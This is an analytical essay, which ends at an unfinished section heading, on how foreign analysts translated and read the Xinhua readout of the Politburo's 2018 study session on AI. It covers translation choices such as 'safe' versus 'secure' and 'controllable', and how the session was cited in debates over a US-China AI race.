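# How foreign analysts translated and read the Chinese Politburo's 2018 study session on AI

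## What happened at the 2018 session, and what can outsiders know about it?

On the afternoon of 31 October 2018 the 25-member Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top policymaking body, met to hear a lecture on artificial intelligence by Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University. Members discussed the lecture, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, made a speech. Such a meeting is called 集体学习 in Chinese, which translators render as "study session", "collective study session" or "group study session". The October meeting was the ninth since a new Politburo had taken office a year before.

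Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary the same day, which China specialists call a readout. It paraphrases Xi's speech, and nearly all foreign analysis of the session relies on it. Some analysts have used it as evidence that China is in an AI race with the United States. Others, mostly since 2024, have argued over whether Xi meant the safety of the technology, national security or political control in the readout's one sentence on the risks of AI. How well the readout supports either use depends on what kind of event a study session is and how little of it is made public.

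The leadership had set its AI policy fifteen months earlier, in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017), with goals up to 2030. In the plan's opening pages, the cabinet called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and said China should build a first-mover advantage in it. English readers had the whole text within two weeks, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina, a project then based at the think tank New America and later at Stanford, translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

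By October 2018 China was also in a trade dispute with Washington. Bishop (2018), in *Politburo signals more support for economy*, an issue of the newsletter Sinocism, reported that the Politburo had met earlier that day and admitted that the economy was getting worse. Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018), in their *Weekly Report*, connected that meeting with American pressure on trade. Study sessions usually take place on the same day as the Politburo's monthly meeting, whatever the topic, so the timing doesn't show that the AI session was a response to these problems. Officials also prepare the sessions months ahead. If this one followed the normal timetable, someone chose the subject in the summer, too early for the bad economic news of late October to have influenced the choice. The trade dispute had begun by then and may have played a part.

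### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions in December 2002. Lu's *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (2007) describes the elaborate preparation for each two-hour meeting. The party's Policy Research Office picks a topic and hands it to the relevant ministries, which assemble a research team and select a lecturer. The party's General Office has to approve the lecturer. The team then has about three months to prepare. Several teams sometimes compete, and the lecturer does not always write the text. Both party offices check the final version, and their officials attend two or three full rehearsals, where they advise the lecturer on volume, tone and pace.

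Lu was writing about Hu's sessions, but the procedure seems to have lasted. An anonymous 2025 explainer in the newsletter ChinaTalk also mentions up to three rehearsals, and a professor who needed over three months to prepare a lecture for 2013. The general secretary's role, however, has changed. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, found that Politburo members and party bodies can both propose topics, but that Xi probably has the final say, including a veto.

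Xi also talks for longer than Hu did. Under Hu, two lecturers spoke for 40 minutes each, and Hu summed up in ten minutes after half an hour of discussion. Xi cut the lecturers to one. In *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, Gore (2020) calculated that Xi's speech at the first session of his tenure, in November 2012, was almost 7,000 Chinese characters long and would have taken about 45 to 50 minutes at his slow reading pace. Gore thinks the sessions under Hu looked like real learning, while those under Xi are closer to "a political charade", because no expert can truly lecture a man who is about to issue the authoritative statement on the same subject. That may be too harsh, since outsiders never see the discussion, and one former lecturer told China Daily (2007) that leaders sometimes disagreed and the debates could be quite vigorous. But the lecturer was describing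 Hu's Politburo, and there is no comparable testimony about the AI session.

Why go to this trouble, if leaders can summon an expert whenever they like? Lu lists seven purposes beyond informing the leaders. Three of them (publicising new programmes, marking anniversaries and spotting talented scholars for government posts) matter little here. The other four are the ones that the editors of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) picked out when they introduced the readout to English readers:

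- Signalling to officials. Every session makes headline news, so officials far from Beijing learn what the centre cares about this month.
- Building consensus. Leaders who have studied an issue together find it easier to agree on a course of action.
- Helping implementation. Staff of the General Office told Chinese reporters that the sessions do much more for carrying out decisions than for improving them.
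- Image building. The sessions present the leaders as studious people who respect expertise.

All four work best when the policy already exists. A lecture that party offices have vetted for three months is unlikely to surprise anyone in the room, and Lu concludes that the sessions are more about symbolism than about making policy. They mainly influence officials lower down. Hart gives the example of the October 2019 session on blockchain. When two government agencies issued guidelines on the technology in 2021, they cited Xi's speech from that session. Gore mentions one possible exception, an education official who lectured in 2006 and believed that the talk had led to larger subsidies for poor rural students. But this is the lecturer's own assessment, and the subsidies may have been coming anyway.

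Textual evidence suggests that Xi was restating policy at the AI session. Near the start of the 2017 plan, the State Council listed the forces behind AI's progress (mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and brain science) and then five "new characteristics" of the technology, from deep learning to autonomous operation. The 2018 readout repeats both lists in the same order and almost word for word. ChinaTalk's author supposes that the session served to clarify how officials should interpret and carry out the plan. The repetition is consistent with that view but doesn't confirm it.

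The choice of lecturer fits too, because Gao Wen was one of the plan's advisers. In 2018 he was a Peking University professor, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and a member of the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the government had formed earlier that year to help implement the plan. ChinaTalk's author notes that Gao is better known as director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has military links, and that he co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. That paper dates from 2021, so it doesn't show what he told the Politburo in 2018.

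### What the readout contains

The readout opens with a paragraph of general themes, chiefly that AI drives a new technological and industrial revolution and that China must speed up AI's "healthy development". It then reports in one sentence that Gao explained the issue and offered opinions and suggestions, and in another that the Politburo members listened carefully and held a discussion. The rest, four long paragraphs in DigiChina's translation, paraphrases Xi.

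Xi begins by calling AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, after the bird at the head of a formation that draws the others along. He says that AI is affecting economies, societies and the structure of international politics, and that developing AI faster will help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" and raise productivity at home.

In the second paragraph, on core technologies, Xi calls for more basic research, for scientists willing to enter the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier, and for China to be among the leaders in AI theory. He says China must keep the critical technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He names its huge quantities of data and the size of its market as advantages, and he wants more training for specialists.

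Xi's third point is about industry. He says China's economy is moving from fast growth to "high-quality" growth and needs AI as a new source of growth. He wants AI companies that pull other firms along, AI in farming and services as well as manufacturing, and infrastructure to support them.

The fourth paragraph covers the most topics. It starts with people's livelihoods (education, health care, housing, transport, and help for disabled and elderly people). Xi then turns to "social governance", a party term that covers both public services and maintaining order, and calls for AI in government decision-making, smart cities, public security and environmental protection. He says China must analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI's development, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". (The Chinese word translated as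 "secure" can also mean "safe".) He then asks for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and moral principles to keep AI's development healthy. Finally, he instructs leading officials at every level to study the technology, coordinate their work and increase policy support.

The sentence on risk is short, given how much people have argued about it since. It names two things to protect but no particular danger. It doesn't mention accidents, misuse, unemployment, protest or machines that escape human control, or specify who should do the analysing and preventing. The surrounding text doesn't settle which danger was meant, since a call to use AI in policing and other government work comes just before the sentence and a call for research on ethics comes just after. Xinhua's editors arranged the paraphrase, so outsiders can't tell whether Xi made these points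 one after another or how long he spent on each.

### What is missing from the record

Outsiders don't have Gao's lecture, the discussion, or the full text of what Xi said, and they will probably never get the first two. Xinhua's reports on study sessions, which Gore calls "sanitised", give the topic, the lecturer and parts of the general secretary's remarks, but routinely leave out the discussion.

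Outsiders may eventually be able to read Xi's speech, because the party sometimes publishes these speeches later. One from a November 2015 session on Marxist political economy appeared in August 2020. Others appear in extracts. *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of Xi's remarks on science and technology from a municipal party office, includes several pages of his speech at a September 2013 study session, and they suggest what a paraphrase can lose. Xi says there that China's gap with developed countries is widening in some fields, and that the country has fallen into a vicious circle of importing technology, falling behind and importing again. Nothing in the 2018 readout is as blunt, though it does include an instruction to pay attention to shortcomings.

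No fuller text of the AI speech appears to be public. Yang Xiujun (杨秀君, 2024) surveyed Xi's statements on AI for a Chinese journal of Marxist studies in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, and would have had every reason to use a complete text. Yang cites the 2018 speech in seven footnotes, all to the report in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, of 1 November 2018. The translators' notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describe the 2018 session as the only earlier one on AI and refer readers to a translation of the Xinhua readout for its contents. A fuller text may still circulate inside the party, or may yet be published, as the 2015 speech was.

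### The nearest substitute

Outsiders do have the full text of another lecture from around the same time. On 26 October 2018, Tan Tieniu gave a talk on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to *China-Internal*, a bulletin from the Indian research centre CCAS. Tan was a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina published a translation a month later in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan 2018).

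Tan called AI a "double-edged sword" and described a "devil camp" of people who think it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He cited a report from that February on malicious uses of AI, by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. His own worries were mostly more immediate: privacy, discrimination, the legal status of machines and an investment bubble. He called the belief that robots will rule the world within 30 years a popular misconception, and considered general AI to be in its starting phase. But he told the legislators that China's AI laws and risk management were "relatively lagging", and that the country would have to ensure "secure, controllable, and reliable development" before it could enjoy the benefits. In translation, these are the same three adjectives that Xi used five days later in the readout's sentence on risk. The phrase was probably already in circulation,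 and if so, its appearance in the readout is weak evidence of new thinking by Xi.

Tan's remarks on competition were more anxious in tone than the readout. He expected international competition to intensify and thought China could lead, but most of his figures showed how far behind it was. He credited the United States with 1,325 high-quality papers at the frontier of AI and China with 248. No Chinese company was among the world's top ten makers of AI chips. He called the American ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that relied on imported components, a disaster that China must not suffer again, and urged the country to develop its own chips and basic software. He also warned that local governments and investors were rushing into AI unrealistically.

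Tan's lecture is not a reliable guide to what the Politburo heard, although DigiChina's title, with its "top Chinese officials", encourages readers to treat it as one. The two lectures had different speakers, from different academies, and different audiences. Nothing shows that Gao saw Tan's text, shared his opinions or chose the same examples. Tan was also addressing legislators, which may be why he dwelt on how far the law had fallen behind. His lecture is good evidence of what a senior scientist could tell high officials about AI in October 2018, including that some people thought it a threat to humanity, but we can't infer from it whether Gao raised the same subject with the Politburo, or what Xi thought of it if he did.

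## How was the readout put into English, and what did the wording change?

DigiChina published a full English translation of the readout on 5 November 2018, five days after the session. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of China's military and technology, and Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, translated it. Their names appear in a footnote to a later policy brief by Imbrie and Kania, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. DigiChina's editors said they translated the readout because Chinese media had covered the session prominently but official outlets had, as often happens, given much less detail in English.

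How much the English reports left out depended on the outlet. In the state newspaper China Daily, Cao (2018), in *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges*, wrote almost entirely about economic growth and innovation, and left out risk, law and ethics. Xinhua's English report was fuller. It survives in a repost by the Chinese news site Dongbei Wang, 东北网's *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018), and includes both the sentence on risk and the call for laws and ethics, but Xinhua's editors cut the clause about global competition. *President Xi demands 'all-round efforts' for improving AI innovation capability* (2018), from the state broadcaster CGTN, includes the competition clause but nothing on risk.

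| Passage in the Chinese readout | Cao (China Daily) | Xinhua in English | CGTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps China win the initiative in global competition | No | No | Yes |
| Use AI in public security | No | No | No |
| Prevent risks and keep AI "controllable" | No | Yes | No |
| Develop laws and ethics for AI | No | Yes | No |

None of the three accounts includes both the competition clause and the risk sentence. Someone who read only CGTN would have thought Xi was preoccupied with the technology contest, while someone who read only Xinhua's English report would have thought he wanted growth and was cautious about risk. These differences probably reflect ordinary cutting for length. All three accounts also omit the call to use AI in public security, which foreign readers might have liked least, but three short articles are too few to show intent. DigiChina's editors were right about the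 lack of detail, but it would be wrong to conclude that Beijing hid the risk sentence from English readers, because Xinhua's English report included it.

The editors also made choices in presenting the translation. Their headline, "Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI", follows Xinhua's Chinese one but puts "healthy development" in quotation marks and drops "our nation's". They set three passages in large type: the sentence on global competition, the call for research and laws on AI's legal and ethical problems, and the instruction to officials to study the technology. They didn't include the risk sentence, although it comes immediately before the passage on law and ethics. Three weeks later Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2018), in *DigiChina Digest*, summarised the session for subscribers with two quotations, on competition and on laws and ethics, and also left out the risk sentence.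 Readers who skimmed would have come away with competition and ethics and missed the risk sentence, which appeared only in the body of the translation.

### "Handhold" and "high ground"

In the sentence on competition, which Yang quotes from the *People's Daily*, Xi calls the faster development of AI an important strategic *zhuashou* (抓手) for China to win the initiative in global competition in science and technology (我们赢得全球科技竞争主动权的重要战略抓手). *Zhuashou* combines the characters for "grab" and "hand". Chinese officials use it for anything that helps them carry out a larger task, such as a pilot project or a target.

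Kania and Creemers chose "handhold", which is close to the literal meaning but sounds strange in English. Gitter and colleagues, in their party-watching newsletter, wrote "tool", and CCAS wrote "starting point". CGTN dropped the noun and called AI development "important" for winning the initiative. These choices change the meaning slightly. A tool is something China already has and can use on a rival, while a starting point implies later steps, and perhaps that China has some way to go. A handhold is one grip among several on a climb. "Lever" might have been the best English word, because it keeps the idea that AI matters for what it can move.

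"Initiative" (主动权) matters more to the meaning of the sentence than *zhuashou* does. A country with the initiative sets the pace and makes others respond, and it can hold that position even if the competition never ends. Gitter and colleagues translated the phrase fully in the body of their newsletter, but the highlights at the top shortened it, calling AI a tool "for China to win in global competition". Without "the initiative", the phrase means winning the competition itself. The following year, a Chinese-language article from the Swiss business school IMD moved further from the readout's wording. It described AI as crucial to winning the global technology 竞赛, a race or contest, where Xi's word in the readout was 竞争, the ordinary term for competition.

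Something similar happened to a line in the next paragraph, in which Xi wants China to be at the front of AI theory and to hold the 制高点 in core technologies. Both DigiChina and Gitter and colleagues translated this as "the high ground". "Commanding heights" would be just as accurate, because the Chinese is a military term for a position that dominates the land around it. "High ground" can suggest moral superiority, which the Chinese term does not, while "commanding heights" recalls Lenin's phrase for the industries that a socialist state must keep in its own hands. Both English phrases keep the image of a hill that only one army can occupy. Cao's version in China Daily, that China should take the lead and command "cutting-edge technologies", drops that image and reads like any government's industrial policy.

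"Occupy the high ground" is a stock phrase that Xi also uses for other technologies. In January 2026, at another Politburo study session, on "future industries", he used it with a stronger verb, calling on China to seize (抢占) the high ground (制高点) of technology and industry, according to the readout. So the translators were right to keep the military image, but it is weak evidence that Xi saw AI as more of a battle than other technologies.

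### Controllable by whom?

The last adjective in the risk sentence, 可控, translates exactly as "controllable", and neither word specifies who does the controlling. An engineer may think of a machine that its operators can correct or switch off. Someone who follows Chinese industrial policy may think of the slogan 自主可控, which contains the same two characters but has a different meaning.

After the Politburo held a second session on AI in April 2025, DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, explained the slogan in the project's *Forum*, which collected short comments by specialists on the session. He wrote that DigiChina usually translates 自主 as "independent" or "indigenous", and that the clear meaning is freedom from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". In the same forum, the technology analyst Paul Triolo read Xi's use of the slogan in 2025 as a direct response to the threat of falling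 behind and to American policies on chips and AI. The slogan also appeared next to *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security") in a Chinese engineering journal, *中国工程科学*, which published a development strategy for China's core AI hardware and software by Gao Lei and colleagues (2021) under the heading "AI *anquan* and independent, controllable development".

The 2018 sentence is probably not a call for home-grown technology. It doesn't contain the characters for "independent", and Xi discusses foreign dependence two paragraphs earlier in the readout, in the passage on core technologies. The Chinese readout of the 2025 session also counts against that reading. There the slogan describes chips and basic software, while Xi uses the 2018 formula separately, about AI itself. The drafters seem to have treated these as different ideas, at least by 2025.

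English readers can easily confuse the two senses, because "control" can mean either mastering a technology or restraining it. The Hong Kong newspaper the South China Morning Post headed its report on the 2018 session *Develop and control*. The line under the headline explained that this meant China's firm grasp of core technologies, but a reader who had just seen "controllable" in the risk sentence could reasonably have thought it meant restraining the machines. Specialists in the 2025 forum also read the word differently. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, grouped "controllability" with "self-reliance" as a reaction to pressures such as American chip controls. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, cited "controllable" as part of a phrase about safety. Both readings could be right for the 2025 readout, which contains both phrases,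 but only the safety reading has a basis in the risk sentence of 2018.

Even with the industrial slogan ruled out, the adjective could refer to control by the operator, the company or the state.

### "Safe" or "secure"?

The risk sentence in Chinese is 要加强人工智能发展的潜在风险研判和防范，维护人民利益和国家安全，确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. *Anquan* (安全) occurs twice, first in the fixed compound for "national security" (国家安全) and then alone, as the first of three qualities that AI should have. It also occurs shortly before, where Xi wants AI used in 公共安全. Kania and Creemers translated this as "public security", which makes an English reader think of the police. "Public safety" would also work, and would cover floods and industrial accidents. Yang seems to understand the term broadly, and mentions warning systems for public-safety incidents together with those for natural disasters.

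Kania and Creemers used "security" or "secure" all three times, which lets English readers see the repetition in the Chinese. But a repeated word need not have the same sense each time, and "national security" is such a set expression that it is weak evidence of what *anquan* means on its own. Xinhua's English report has "national security" and then, in a new paragraph, "safe, reliable and controllable". In the 2025 forum, Wagner and Zhou also used "safe" when they quoted the 2018 phrase as proof that Chinese leaders had mentioned AI safety years before. Webster added a note there that *anquan* could also be "secure", as DigiChina had translated it in 2018. He called the right translation "challenging, rarely perfect", and dependent on context.

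Official English translations don't settle what Xi meant by *anquan*, but they follow a rough pattern. When the word describes AI, state translators tend to write "safe", as they did in 2018 and again in Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), which says AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". When it is a noun in a list of problems, they may write "security". Six weeks before the 2018 session, Xi sent a letter to an AI conference in Shanghai, and the official bilingual text, 新华网's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), lists new issues in "law, security, employment, ethics and governance". The pattern may only reflect English grammar and habit, and it doesn't show that the translators had asked anyone what Xi meant.

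Later Chinese documents are a little more helpful on what *anquan* means. A government expert committee reused the three adjectives in June 2019 in *新一代人工智能治理原则*, a set of principles for "responsible AI" that also covers fairness, privacy and misuse. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, turns the adjectives into nouns for qualities of the technology and lists fairness with them. In both texts *anquan* describes a quality of an AI system, which fits "safe" well, and also "secure" in the sense of hard to attack, but fits poorly with a purely national meaning. Because both texts came after the session, though, they may use the old wording in a new sense.

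One can see how much hangs on the adjective by changing nothing else in the sentence:

> China must do more to assess and guard against AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and make sure that AI is **safe**, reliable and controllable.

> China must do more to assess and guard against AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and make sure that AI is **secure**, reliable and controllable.

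The two versions differ only in a distinction that an English translator had to introduce. A reader of the first version will probably picture an AI system that hurts people. "Reliable" then means that the system works as its designers intended, and "controllable" means that they can stop it if it doesn't. The "potential risks" at the start are accidents and malfunctions, and national security is one of the things a malfunction could damage. A reader of the second version is more likely to picture an enemy. The risks are then hacking, espionage and sabotage, "reliable" means that nobody has tampered with the system, and "controllable" means that the right people control it. An analyst looking for Chinese interest in AI safety would quote the first version and might pass over the second.

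In English, "safety" and "security" refer to different problems. Imbrie and Kania, writing about military AI, worry both about failures, accidents and unexpected behaviour and about attackers who corrupt data or exploit a system's weaknesses. They propose that Washington discuss both problems with rivals. Knowing which one Xi had in mind in 2018 would help a diplomat judge whether Beijing would be interested, but *anquan* can mean either.

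For this reason some specialists write "safety/security" wherever *anquan* appears. The slash correctly indicates that Chinese has one word for both. It doesn't show whether the speaker meant one sense or both, and readers tend to keep the one they were looking for. It also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of security a Chinese official might mean by *anquan*, such as protection against hackers, independence from foreign suppliers or the safety of party rule. Imbrie and Kania were writing in English and meant both when they wrote "safety **and** security", but using "and" in a translation of Xi's sentence would claim more than the Chinese supports. A footnote like Webster's is clumsier than a slash, but it gives the Chinese word and makes clear that the translator had to choose.

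## How did the session become evidence of a US–China AI race?

The idea of a race appeared in English-language coverage within hours of Xinhua's report. Bishop put "winning the technology race" in the headline of that day's Sinocism. In the opening paragraphs, the only ones outside the paywall, he wrote that Xi had made clear that China aims to "seize the commanding heights of AI" and develop its own core technologies. He added that the party "clearly sees" AI as the main technology battleground of the future, and that the winner will have "massive economic, social and military advantages".

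Bishop's sentence fairly summarizes the readout on commanding heights and core technologies, but he added the references to a battleground and a winner himself, and his readers couldn't have told which half came from Xi. In Xinhua's paraphrase, Xi doesn't mention the armed forces or name the United States. Bishop may still have been right about what the party believed, since the 2017 AI plan had already called AI a new focus of international competition.

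The South China Morning Post ran a headline in which Xi urged China to use AI in a "race for tech future", but the article leaves out Xi's sentence on global competition. Its closest reference to a race is the reporter's comment that Xi's remarks underscored Beijing's "continued ambition for technological dominance", despite American complaints about theft and unfair practices. The only outside commentator, Zhang Lifan, talked about self-reliance. The headline also fits poorly with the reporter's statement that foreign fears of Chinese dominance had led Beijing to soften its approach at a recent AI conference in Shanghai and call for international cooperation.

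Two days after the session, Gitter and colleagues gave it three short paragraphs in their Party Watch report, between items on the Politburo's economic meeting and Xi's phone call with Donald Trump. But they quoted the sentence about competition, along with Xi's wish for China to be at the forefront of AI theory.

| Theme in the readout | Bishop (Sinocism) | SCMP | Gitter and colleagues (Party Watch) |
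|---|---|---|---|
| Global competition | Yes, as a battleground with a winner | In the headline, without Xi's sentence | Yes, quoted |
| Self-reliance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public security | Not in the free part | Yes | No |
| Risk | Not in the free part | No | No |
| Law and ethics | Not in the free part | No | No |

Someone who relied on the newspaper and the Party Watch report would not have known that Xi had mentioned risks, laws or ethics. Most likely, these were left out because, during a trade dispute, a Chinese leader's remarks about competition were more newsworthy than his call for healthy development.

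### Allen's two conclusions

Gregory Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 for AI conferences, where he met diplomats, military researchers, think-tank experts and executives. He set out what he had learned as a numbered list of judgements in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published in February 2019 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

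Allen's first judgement is that China's leaders think being at the forefront of AI is critical to global military and economic competition. He supports it mainly with the 2017 plan. He uses the study session to support his second judgement, that these leaders want China to lead the world in AI and depend less on imported technology. He quotes one line from Xi's speech in which Xi wants China to march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and occupy "the high ground" in core technologies, and another in which Xi tells officials to attend to China's shortcomings and make sure core technologies are "firmly grasped in our own hands".

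Allen then compares these lines with the 2017 plan and with Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from May 2015. He finds the same two conclusions there, and says that Xi "reiterated" them and that the leadership "continues to subscribe" to them. This is a modest claim, and the readout supports it. Both lines he quotes come from the readout's paragraph on core technologies, and he doesn't use the sentence on global competition in this passage. He stretches the text only in reading "front ranks" as world leadership, because several countries can be in the front rank at once. But the 2017 plan supports that conclusion without the session, since it aims for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

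Allen also reported, from sources other than the study session, that Chinese officials were afraid of an AI arms race. In July 2018 Fu Ying, vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of China's legislature, told a large conference that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". One official told Allen privately that AI might make states more willing to attack, because they would risk fewer casualties. A scholar at a military think tank favoured something like arms control for AI, but thought it would be uniquely difficult because the technology is cheap and hard to monitor. In September a government think tank published a white paper that called on Beijing to avoid AI arms races between countries.

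Allen didn't take these statements at face value, pointing out that China was developing and exporting increasingly autonomous weapons while its diplomats worried about them. In April 2018 China had supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. Allen still thought the officials could be sincere, since states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

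The seventh judgement in Allen's list is that China sees AI as "a race of two giants" between itself and the United States. He took the phrase from a study that Tsinghua University in Beijing published in July 2018, three months before the Politburo met. Allen attributes the view to "China's government and industry", but a university report is limited support for such a broad claim, even from someone who had spent months talking to officials and executives.

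### What Kania did with the sentence she had translated

Elsa Kania, who had translated the readout with Rogier Creemers, quoted it in June 2019 in written testimony on Chinese military AI to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Near the end of her statement, published in the commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), she writes that AI is "a new frontier of U.S.-China rivalry" and that Chinese leaders are determined to seize its "strategic commanding heights". She then quotes Xi's sentence on AI as a "handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition, but not the readout's sentence on risk.

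The statement runs to nearly forty pages, and very little of it depends on this quotation. Kania had stronger evidence for her military claims than the 2018 readout, which is about technology and the economy. In August 2014 the Politburo held a study session on military innovation, at which Xi told the armed forces to narrow the gap and leap ahead as quickly as possible. At the party congress of October 2017 he urged them to speed up "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into weapons and command. A textbook from China's National Defense University added a section on military competition in AI the same year, and Kania quotes the phrase "strategic commanding heights" from it as well.

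Kania quotes Xi as evidence of the rivalry, but on the next page she calls the frequent talk of an "AI arms race" "problematic", because AI is a general-purpose technology and treating it as a weapon can mislead. She still worries that the two militaries will overestimate each other and put speed before safety, and she suggests that Washington consider supporting talks with China on AI safety and security.

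Imbrie and Kania took the same position in their 2019 policy brief. Their first note cites the readout to support the statement that American, Chinese and Russian leaders all see AI as a strategic technology that could determine national competitiveness. The same note lists a White House order on keeping American leadership in AI. Alongside that order, Xi's speech looks like just one of several signs that the great powers had reached the same opinion. The brief also warns that the notion of an AI arms race could make matters worse, and says that machine-learning techniques "do not themselves constitute weapons systems".

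### The objections of Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot

Two other witnesses on Kania's panel were more sceptical. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. He attributed the opposite belief to what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People use "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to swarms of drones, so a claim that a country leads in AI can mean almost anything. He proposed dividing the subject into parts and measuring each one.

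China led in the number of AI patents and papers, but Ding found their quality much lower. Inventors later filed abroad only 4% of the patent applications they first filed in China, compared with 32% for the United States and 40% for Japan. In 2016, Chinese AI papers received 15% fewer citations than the world average, while American papers received 83% more. The United States had the main developers of 66% of the world's open-source AI software, and China had those of 13%. China was ahead in some areas, notably facial recognition. Ding advised worrying less about supremacy over China and more about accidents and loss of control.

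Helen Toner, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, compared AI with electricity. She argued that military uses are a small part of what such a technology can do, so broad restrictions on sharing research would slow American laboratories and drive their researchers abroad. Her comparison also implies, though she didn't say so, that it is hard to say what winning an AI race would mean, since no country won a race for electricity.

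Neither Ding nor Toner mentions the Politburo session, though Ding cites Tan Tieniu's speech to the legislature for its warning about dependence on American components. Their objections to the race narrative predated the hearing. On 16 November 2018, sixteen days after the session, they and Remco Zwetsloot published *Beyond the AI Arms Race* in *Foreign Affairs*, with a subtitle about "the dangers of zero-sum thinking". The magazine ran it as a review essay, which suggests that a book prompted it rather than Xi's speech. At the hearing, Ding cited the essay as evidence that American firms led in self-driving cars and that China's semiconductor fund had spent only a fraction of its $150 billion.

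When the commissioners asked questions, Toner suggested that Kania and Ding could both be right, because Ding had studied what China could currently do and Kania what it intended and hoped to do. She said China was clearly paying attention to AI, but the indicators suggested that it had "not yet had significant success". Kania didn't entirely accept this, and pointed to hypersonic weapons and the military's use of machine learning on satellite data as real results.

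Toner's distinction is a good way to judge the session as evidence. Xi's speech shows that he wanted China to be at the forefront of AI and independent of foreign suppliers, but not how close China was to achieving this. His instruction to attend to shortcomings suggests that he thought it had some way to go. Ding's patent counts don't refute Allen's two conclusions, because those conclusions are about ambition.

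### Which came first?

Talk of an AI race was already respectable before Xi's speech. In their notes, Imbrie and Kania list a 2016 article titled *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, and one by Kania from April 2018 which argued that the pursuit of AI was more than an arms race. Kania had told the same commission in February 2017 that China might compete with the United States in AI or even leapfrog it. In 2018 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives published a white paper warning that Chinese investment in AI threatened American leadership. Ding complained that the paper's only evidence was China's total spending on research.

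European analysts used similar language. *The China dream goes digital* (2018), by Godement, Stanzel and colleagues, surveys Chinese writing on technology up to September of that year and doesn't mention the session. One chapter is about China as a competitor in "the global technological race", and in the introduction Godement says that some people compare US–China competition to a new arms race. Some of this language came from China. Huang Qixuan of Shanghai Jiaotong University, whose work the volume discusses, had argued in June 2018 that a transfer of power between the two countries was likely to bring a new round of major technological change. Kania is calmer in her chapter, where she reports a general consensus that China was still trying to catch up.

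The session gave analysts a recent statement on AI from Xi himself, made to the Politburo at its first study session on the subject. It didn't supply a new policy that might have changed their minds, and Allen says that Xi was repeating the plans of 2015 and 2017. But until then, an analyst who wanted to show that Beijing saw AI as a competition usually had to quote the cabinet. Quoting Xi probably made the case more persuasive to people who already half believed it, though nobody has measured the effect. The older evidence stayed in use. When Commissioner Thea Lee opened the 2019 hearing, she cited the plan to lead the world by 2030 rather than the speech.

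### The argument in 2025

Specialists disagreed in a similar way after the Politburo's second AI session, in April 2025, this time in a single forum, DigiChina. Paul Triolo thought the leadership saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He described a growing sense in Beijing that the United States meant to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most mental tasks, and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. He concluded that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy".

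Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the same session differently. She agreed that China was competing with the United States and that its leaders thought they could win. But she thought they expected to win through widespread use of AI across the economy "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". As evidence, she noted that since the release of ChatGPT the government had improved access to data and computing power across the country, and had not put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

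Loke and Triolo agree more than the word "supremacy" suggests. Both describe a competition that they think Beijing takes seriously, but they differ over what the countries are competing for. The readout supports Loke's view better, because, as Toner noted in the same forum, it doesn't mention AGI or even large language models. But Toner also cautioned that the readout offered only a brief glimpse of the party's thinking, and Triolo's argument was about how Beijing saw American plans, which a public summary might well leave out. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought Chinese policymakers seemed tacitly in favour of AGI as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safeguards. Kevin Neville doubted that rivalry was the right framing at all, since governments everywhere were investing in AI for much the same reasons.

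## Did the sentence on risk express concern about AI safety or about control?

The analysts who treated the session as evidence of a race mostly left out the risk sentence, and the argument over its meaning started late. The sentence has three plausible readings. On the technical reading, Xi was worried about AI systems themselves, which might fail, behave unpredictably or escape their operators' control. On the national-security reading, he was worried about the state's control over a technology that enemies could attack or turn against China. On the political reading, he wanted to stop AI from disturbing public order or weakening the party's rule. The dispute is largely about emphasis because these worries overlap. A faulty system in a power station, for example, could cause all three kinds of harm at once.

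### What the rest of the paragraph suggests

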